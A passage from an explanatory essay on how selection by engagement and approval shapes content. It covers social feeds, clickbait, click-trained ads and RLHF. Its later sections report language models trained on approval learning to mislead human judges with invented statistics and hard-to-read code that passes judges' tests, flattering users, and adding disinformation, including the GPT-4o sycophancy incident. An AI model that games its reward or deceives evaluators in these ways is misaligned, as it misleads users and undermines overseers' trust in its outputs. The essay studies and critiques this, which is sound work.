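The expected net value of a session to the reflective self, $S$, and the expected number of items, $T$, are

$$S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wanted. This part lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item is worth $\bar v - W$. The second term covers the $p/(1-p)$ extra items that the user watches afterwards, which take time but have no value to the user. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if $S$ is not negative.

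Take $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$, and let the platform make its content more and more moreish:

| Moreishness | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Sessions get longer as the user gets less from them, until the user suddenly gives up the platform. Sessions are longest just before that, when the user gets nothing from them. The platform could also have reached 10 items per session by holding the user's real interest for longer. With no moreishness and $q = 0.9$, a session has 10 items and a net value of 10. Someone who looks only at session lengths can't tell these two cases apart.

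Tempting content can also be good content. Suppose that value rises with moreishness as $\bar v = 2 + 0.8p$. The net value of a session then rises from 5 to 6 as moreishness goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to 0 at about 0.9, when sessions are between 13 and 14 items long. A platform that checked with its users early on would find that longer sessions made them happier, and might then stop checking.

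The platform in this model tries to make its users happy, not to make money at their expense. It fails because it infers what they want from their behaviour. If the model is right, removing the profit motive would not be enough to solve the problem.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues state this openly, but not everyone will accept it. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how a session will go on average, so their expected benefit never falls below zero. People who keep underestimating how long they will scroll could do worse. As evidence that something is wrong, Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who gave up social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. These results fit the model, but also many other explanations.

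### When clickbait and quality rise together

The two-selves model leaves out the people who make the content. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for a place in the feed and can put effort into quality, $x$, or into tricks such as clickbait, $y$. In their simplest example,

$$\text{engagement} = x + y, \qquad \text{cost} = x + \gamma y, \qquad \text{value to the reader} = x - \frac{y}{t} + \alpha$$

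Here $\gamma$ is less than 1, so getting engagement takes less effort with clickbait than with quality. The reader's tolerance for clickbait is $t$, and $\alpha$ is the value the reader gets from a post that took no effort. The platform shows each reader the post with the most engagement, but readers refuse any post whose value to them is negative.

A creator who wants more engagement adds clickbait first, because it takes little effort. Once the reader is about to leave, the creator can add more clickbait only by also adding quality to compensate. With $t = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, a post with clickbait of 1 needs no quality, one with clickbait of 2 needs quality of 1, and one with clickbait of 3 needs quality of 2. The posts with the highest quality therefore have the most clickbait. But all three are worth zero to the reader, because the clickbait cancels out what the quality adds.

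Immorlica and colleagues prove that clickbait and quality rise together in this way when clickbait takes some effort to produce and all readers tolerate it equally. If readers' tolerance differs, the pattern holds among posts aimed at the same kind of reader, but not necessarily across the whole feed. The result also assumes that readers know what a post is worth to them before they open it. Real clickbait works largely because they don't, so creators may be able to attract readers with lower quality than in the model.

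If readers are all alike and clickbait takes more effort to make, the average quality of what they read falls, because creators still need clickbait to compete and have less effort left for quality. Ranking by engagement can also be worse for readers than showing them posts at random. Under random ranking, creators have no reason to add clickbait, so in the example readers get low-effort posts worth 1 to them instead of elaborate posts worth 0. With two kinds of readers, either engagement ranking or random ranking can be better for them. If readers' tolerance for clickbait varies widely, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, because under engagement ranking creators each aim at a narrow group and have little reason to invest in quality.

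Immorlica and colleagues looked for a correlation between clickbait and quality in Twitter users' ratings of tweets. They used the author's anger as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality, and found a weak correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may show only that angry tweets get more likes, not that they are better.

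### Anger and bad news

The ratings came from an audit by Milli and colleagues, who tested how Twitter's algorithm affected what people saw, beyond the effect of their choices of whom to follow. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a website for paid tasks. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

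The table shows the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. A positive number means the engagement-ranked feed scored higher. Participants answered the questions about political sides only for tweets they considered political.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents or allies | – | +0.24 |
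| Reader's feelings about political opponents | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's picks led readers to report more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness (+0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness but less anger, since a platform's owners want people to come back. The algorithm seems to have favoured tweets that provoke strong feelings, especially anger.

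These tweets differed in subject and author as well as tone, so the audit can't isolate the effect of tone. Experiments at Upworthy, a news website famous for clickbait, come closer to doing so. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They then picked a few of the most promising, showed each visitor one at random, and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks.

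In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%. Each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These are relative changes, so at the average click rate of 1.39%, an additional negative word adds about three clicks for every 10,000 people who see the headline. No reader would notice this difference, but repeated selection could amplify it. If writers copied headlines in proportion to their click rates, a steady advantage of 2.3% would double the odds of the more negative version in about 30 rounds.

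The kind of negative word also mattered. Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, words associated with fear lowered it, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. The anger result seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, where anger stood out. Robertson and colleagues point out that clicking on a headline is private, while people who share a post reveal something about themselves to others. If that explains the difference, a feed ranked by shares and replies would favour angrier posts than one ranked by clicks, even with the same audience.

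Upworthy's headlines also became less likely to be clicked over time. A headline published one standard deviation later had about 27% lower odds of a click, a far bigger effect than any emotional word had. Readers may have grown tired of the style, as Martindale's theory of boredom would predict. But Facebook also changed its algorithm in response to sites like Upworthy, and that could have changed who saw the headlines.

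Matias, Munger and colleagues report, in a correction to their paper on the archive of these trials, that Upworthy probably failed to randomise properly between June 2013 and January 2014, which may affect 22% of the tests. The suspected cause is a cache, which stores a copy of a page to save time and would have served one headline to everyone until the copy expired (Upworthy Research Archive, 2024). Competing headlines would then have been shown at different times of day rather than to random groups of people. This probably added noise more than it favoured negative words, since there is no obvious reason why the cache would have served negative headlines at better times. But Robertson and colleagues published before the fault came to light, and a new analysis without the suspect tests would be more reassuring.

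### What people said they wanted

The last row of the audit's table comes closest to measuring value. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, which is evidence against the view that engagement ranking simply overrides what people want. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed, so at least for politics, the feed that people spent more time on was not the one they said they preferred.

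This suggests exploitation but doesn't show that the tweets lacked substance. Participants said what they wanted just after reading each tweet, not after a week of thinking about it. They were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured each feed at a single moment. The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either, because people had spent years learning what the algorithm rewards and writing tweets accordingly. That would make the audit underestimate the algorithm's long-run effect.

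Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed for each participant by taking the roughly twenty tweets from both feeds and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one, and it made readers happier.

But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also did not clearly improve how readers felt about their opponents compared with the engagement-ranked feed. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore strengthen their bias towards their own group.

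This result comes from an exploratory analysis with very few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement. Readers might welcome polite tweets from the other side if any were available. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more tweets from their own side. Still, trying to [fix feeds by asking people what they value](#) may not work, because some people may sincerely value seeing their opponents insulted.

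### When the most active people count for more

A popularity ranking adds up many people's reactions, and some people react much more than others. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site to study the effects of this (*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, 2026). Participants saw ten articles about the same event, each labelled with its political leaning, and clicked on one. They could then say they would like or share it. In a preliminary test with 432 people, those on the far left and far right said they would like or share the article 47% to 50% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone else.

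In the main experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed as others clicked. One version gave an article one point for each click and showed everyone the same ranking. The other gave 101 points instead of one when the reader also liked or shared the article, and it ranked articles separately for the left, the centre and the right, using only each group's own reactions. Under the second rule, a reader who likes or shares half of the articles they click on adds an average of 51 points per click, while a reader who likes or shares 35% of them adds 36.

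With the second version, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly at the expense of centrist ones. In the shared ranking, centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 out of 10 and far-right articles 7.7. In the ranking for the right, far-right articles moved up to 3.2 and centrist ones dropped to 5.5. D'Ignazi and colleagues estimate that moving an article up one place raises its chance of a click by about 9%, so the top article gets roughly twice as many clicks as an equally attractive one at the bottom.

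Keen readers push an article up the ranking, and more moderate readers then click on it partly because it is near the top. So a loop can drift towards the preferences of its most active judges even when most judges want something else, and without anyone's taste becoming more extreme.

The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations, personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation. Personalisation can increase polarisation without exploitation, since a ranking based only on right-leaning readers will contain more of what they like. The results also varied by topic. The shift towards extreme articles was not statistically significant for climate change, and polarisation did not increase for gender policies. With only three separate rankings per topic and version,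 some of these differences could be due to chance. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on, not whether they found the articles worth reading or changed their minds.

### Writing advertisements for clicks

A company can train a language model directly on clicks instead of waiting for writers to notice what works. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with a tool that rewrites advertisers' texts for Facebook.

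Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture and the same target audience. Jiang and colleagues paired up these texts, marked the one with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred, and trained a language model on the pairs as in RLHF. The preferences therefore came from thousands of Facebook users who clicked or scrolled past without knowing they were judging anything.

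The language model tended to write texts that were too long, so Jiang and colleagues added a penalty for length. People may really click more on longer texts, as they did on Upworthy's longer headlines, or the reward model may have overrated length. Either way, the engineers had noticed that texts could score well without being good advertising, and they could correct this because length is easy to measure. A subtler flaw would be harder to notice and penalise.

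From February to April 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or an older one trained to imitate good advertisements. The new model raised advertisers' click rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the 95% interval is wide, at roughly 1% to 13%. Those given the new model also made 18.5% more versions of their texts, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that they liked the suggestions.

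Jiang and colleagues report clicks, views, and the numbers of advertisements and versions. They acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a reliable training signal. They do not report whether people who clicked went on to buy anything, whether they were glad they had, or whether the new texts were as accurate as the old ones. The result shows that training on clicks produces more clicks from real people. *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 study, did check for false claims in texts from models trained to win over an audience, although that audience was simulated.

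The text was also limited in how far it could drift, because advertisers had to approve every version before anyone saw it and the training used only one batch of past results. Jiang and colleagues suggest training the model on the results of its own advertisements, which would turn this single round of selection into a continuing loop.

### Short videos and feeds made by AI

Short-video feeds are perhaps the purest case of selection by viewing time, because the next video starts by itself and people can react just by not swiping. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (*Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, 2026) tested whether recommendation algorithms favour shallow videos. They used a language model to grade the depth of about 150,000 videos from 0 (mainly amuses or impresses) to 6 (builds a general principle viewers can apply elsewhere). They then trained 13 algorithms to predict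 which videos people would watch, and compared the depth of the recommended videos with that of randomly selected ones.

Deng and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the algorithms favour shallow videos. On a scale from 0 to 100, videos picked at random from the full dataset had an average depth of 6.6, and the 13 algorithms' recommendations averaged between 6.7 and 7.6. In a smaller sample, four algorithms recommended shallower videos than a random selection, and most recommended slightly deeper ones. The whole dataset is strikingly shallow. It records a week of real use of a short-video platform, so the platform's own ranking, and years of creators adapting to it, had probably shaped the dataset before the test began. A random selection from it can't show what people would have made or watched without that ranking.

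Depth in this sense also differs from substance. Dance and comedy videos score close to 0, but someone may remember a good joke for years. Videos without a usable transcript also count as 0, which lowers all the averages.

Generative AI makes it much cheaper to supply such feeds. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) reports that TikTok offers creators an assistant that drafts scripts and YouTube has a tool that suggests video ideas, and that both make it cheaper to follow trends. Some feeds consist entirely of AI-generated clips. OpenAI released its video model Sora 2 in September 2025 with an app. *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) describes the app as a stream of ten-second clips that users could like, comment on and remix. Meta launched a similar product called Vibes.

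These apps combine Artbreeder's remixing with an endless feed, so they could in principle select for attention faster than any earlier system. Users can make a variant by typing a sentence and waiting briefly, whereas a film crew once needed a day. There is still little evidence about what the apps select for. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of public discussions about "slop", a disparaging word for cheaply made AI-generated content, suggests that fast cuts and bright colours make such videos hard to look away from. This is a reasonable guess based on earlier research into attention, but the study did not measure how long anyone watched.

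*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) analysed comments on Sora videos. Many commenters praised a clip's realism or the idea behind it. Others checked whether objects moved as they would in reality and pointed out mistakes, so at least some viewers were responding to more than bright colours. But comments are a poor measure of regret, because someone who watched for an hour and wished they hadn't is unlikely to say so under the last video.

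## Do language models trained on approval learn to convince people instead of being right?

Meta's advertising model got more clicks after training on clicks, but Jiang and colleagues did not report whether its texts stayed accurate. Accuracy is easier to check when every question has a known right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used such questions to test whether training on approval makes a language model right more often or only more convincing.

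### More convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, about 34 on average.

Human judges then decided whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether they came from the model before or after RLHF. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts. For the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

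Wen and colleagues trained the models using automatic substitutes for these judges. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they used a simple rule instead of a reward model, rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule was meant to imitate judges in a pilot study, who had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. It correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the judges agreed with each other (0.63).

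After training, the judges approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

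The last column shows the *false positive rate*, which rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model got wrong can't explain the rise. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance after training.

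The judges used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setup, which is too many for a few gullible people to have caused the result.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often visibly inconsistent. An argument might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and used better-chosen quotations or invented statistics. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program,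 but it passed every test the judge wrote. The untrained model's program usually failed the judge's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing stories

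Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work, but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter as the answer about 98% of the time. They examined the code and reported what they found in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

The stories were about 5,000 tokens long on average (a token is a word or part of a word), and the training code cut them off after 482. Chandna and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-4o, whether the remaining text was enough to determine the right answer. It judged that the text was not enough for about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

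The human judges did have the story, so the finding that they accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained still holds. The re-examination changes the explanation for it. Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice, but a company that wanted a model to answer questions about stories would normally give it the stories.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. This time, reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had ended at about 50%.

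This is strong evidence against the original interpretation, but it covers only the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the study with human judges, who are needed to test whether a model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing in the other 28%. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Nobody has rerun that experiment with these faults corrected.

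According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real judges often lack the time to check a long text. This is a fair reason to give the reward model little information, but a weaker one for hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer, since a judge's lack of time doesn't prevent that model from reading. The original paper also mentioned neither restriction, so its readers could not take them into account.

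### When neither side can reach the truth

The most plausible lesson is that exploitation grows when neither the judge nor the generator can find out what is true. In the two-trait selection equation, substance improves only if the variants differ in substance and the judge tends to pick the better ones. A model that hasn't read the story can only guess, so its answers differ little in how well the story supports them, and a reward model that hasn't read the story can't favour the better-supported answers. The arguments still differ in how persuasive they sound, so selection favours the more persuasive ones.

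One of Chandna and colleagues' runs complicates this account. They kept Llama 3.1 but brought back the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the reward hacking did not return. However, they counted reward hacking only when reward rose and accuracy fell, so rising reward with flat accuracy would not have qualified. The run shows that a model needs the story to learn to answer correctly, but it is less clear how much lacking the story encourages persuasive falsehoods.

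Experiments with people also suggest that learning the correct answers helps them judge which models to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. For some participants the model had always been right in earlier conversations, and for others it had always been wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

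The participants talked to the unreliable model several times about questions they felt confident about, but didn't learn to distrust it unless someone told them the answers. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. Jones and colleagues instructed the model to persuade, so the experiment can't show what training on approval does. But it suggests that people who rate answers without learning which were right won't become better judges through practice alone.

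### How preference data produce flattery

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Unlike the invented statistics in the reading task, it can appeal to people even when they could easily check the answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on preferences makes sycophancy more common.

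Suppose that a user's message contains a false belief, and that the starting model agrees with it in a share $p$ of its answers and corrects it in the rest. RLHF with penalty strength $\tau$ multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Write $m_1$ for the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ among the agreeing answers and $m_0$ for the average among the correcting ones. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

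$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. For example, suppose the model at first agrees with the user 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correcting one. With $\tau = 1$, the share of agreeing answers rises to 40%. If developers halve the penalty to $\tau = 0.5$, it rises to 65% instead. A model that at first agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7% under this weaker penalty, so a model that rarely endorses falsehoods at first is harder to corrupt.

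The average reward can be a poor guide to the effect of training when a few answers score extremely well. Suppose that correcting answers all score 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −1 and the remaining 1% score 6, so agreement scores worse on average. With a strong penalty of $\tau = 10$, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 20% to about 19%. With $\tau = 1$, the same reward model raises it to 52%, because the exponential weights the rare high scores heavily. A developer who saw flattery fall under the strong penalty could then weaken the penalty and get much more flattery.

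Shapira and colleagues show that if the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones when the log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer are positive on average. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward, because a few cases in which raters firmly reject a flattering falsehood can outweigh many mild preferences for flattery. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

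Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it. If they are right, thumbs-up buttons would be a riskier source of training data than hired raters who judge other people's conversations.

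Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to each of a set of factual questions, then had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

On most questions, the reward models favoured the correction. When Shapira and colleagues generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. Training on human preferences can therefore make a model more willing to correct people, depending on the question. The 128 answers came from a model instructed to agree or disagree, so they may differ from what it would have written without those instructions.

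Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \tau \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the first example, where agreeing answers always score 1 point more, this comes to exactly 1 point. Using the formula requires knowing which beliefs are false and detecting when an answer endorses them. A model in training could also learn to endorse a false belief in ways the detector misses, such as presenting only the evidence for it.

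### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This kind of failure reached ChatGPT users in April 2025 through an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

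The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not report removing the changes one at a time, so the ratings likely contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause.

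OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision.

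The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had helped train the model. If a model learns to earn thumbs-ups by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-ups will show an improvement. The testers' vague impression was more informative than its vagueness suggested, because it didn't come from the training signal.

Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could clearly see the problem from its monitoring, which included user feedback. So users as a group were able to recognise the flattery. They seem to have found it easier to approve of one pleasant answer than of the model's behaviour over a weekend. Similarly, in the two-selves model, the impulsive self keeps watching a feed after the reflective self has had enough.

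OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and then restored the earlier version of the model. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

The best evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. To measure how common flattery was, the researchers first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Eleven leading language models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases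 on average.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read an answer that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that was either sycophantic or not. In all three, people rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports a difference in rated quality of about 9%.

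In the experiment with real conflicts, the flattering conversations also raised participants' sense of being in the right by about 25% and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by about 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. Neither a warm, human-like style nor telling people that the answer came from another person made a clear difference to these judgements, so the effects seem to have come from the support itself.

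It is harder to say whether the supportive answers lacked substance for the people who received them. Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants months later which advice they were glad to have had. For the imagined conflicts, the standard was a Reddit forum's verdict, which is reasonable but fallible. For the real ones, the model had only one side of the story, which was not enough to determine who was in the wrong, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Still, a model that sides with people in half of the cases where everyone else thinks they behaved badly probably gives many of them bad advice.

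Many people, but far from all, also prefer a flattering model when they can compare it with others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic model, a neutral one and a challenging one, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic model was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice.

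More flattery does not always make a model more popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to create four versions of one model: objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, and an ordinary version with no special instructions. They first tested each version's accuracy when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

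They then had 200 people discuss political topics with one of the versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed small differences. The ratings may also have levelled off because the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic, much as gull chicks' pecking levelled off as the rod got thicker.

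If so, developers would gain little approval by making their models more flattering, but would lose approval by making them more objective. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so in that task the objective version's lower ratings did not reflect worse results. People may have rated it lower because it was less tactful. Naveed and Fain told it to be respectful, but also to point out problems and hold its ground, and their comparison can't show whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it.

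### Votes on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards put similar pressure on many companies. Chatbot Arena ranks models by its users' votes. Developers use the ranking to advertise their models and can use votes of this kind to train them. Wen and colleagues point out that such feedback often comes from anonymous, untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on a comparison. They cite earlier studies in which people approved of flawed answers for being assertive, flattering or wordy. In another study they cite, a model trained on the upvotes of a question-and-answer site learned to write longer, lower-quality answers.

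Statisticians can correct a ranking for features like these by adding them to the Bradley–Terry model. If models $i$ and $j$ have strengths $b_i$ and $b_j$, and their answers have measured style features $z_i$ and $z_j$, the corrected model assumes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(b_i - b_j + \gamma \cdot (z_i - z_j)\big)$$

The features can include an answer's length and how many headings, lists and bold phrases it has. The coefficients $\gamma$, which are fitted to the votes along with the strengths, measure how much each feature helps an answer win. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are usually longer, which adds 0.30. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of only 53% between answers of equal length.

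Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a correction of this kind in 2024 and found that length mattered much more than headings, lists or bold text. Tone is harder to correct for because nobody can count it directly. A classifier has to rate how cheerful or confident each answer sounds, and its mistakes carry over into the ranking.

The correction can also discount real merit. If a longer answer wins because it covers a case the shorter one misses, the formula still attributes part of the win to length. Undercorrection is probably the more serious problem, because the formula can correct only for features that somebody has thought to measure. The trained model in the reading task won approval with consistent arguments and invented evidence, and correcting for length and formatting would have left most of that advantage. Correcting the ranking also doesn't change the votes, so a developer who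 trains a model on the raw votes will still reward long answers.

### Training on an audience's response

Unlike raters, customers and voters aren't asked to decide which answer is better, and training a model on their reactions may reward false claims. In two studies, researchers trained models this way, using other language models as the training audience, and counted the false claims.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the audience's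 comments.

The table shows how often another language model found problems in the texts before and after training with the second method:

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
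| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten figures rose. The tenth, disinformation in Llama's social media posts, fell by more than a quarter even though the audience liked the posts better, so pleasing an audience does not always require more falsehoods.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, though the paper's summary makes them sound larger. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% of sales pitches to 2.41%. Qwen's sales pitches also became more deceptive while winning almost no additional customers, so the audience was not always responding to the false claims.

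El and Zou tested one result on real people. They showed participants pairs of sales texts written by Llama before and after training, and participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56%). So a model can learn to please people by practising on simulated ones. The test doesn't show whether false claims led people to choose these texts, but they can't have been the main reason, because fewer than 3% of the texts contained misrepresentation.

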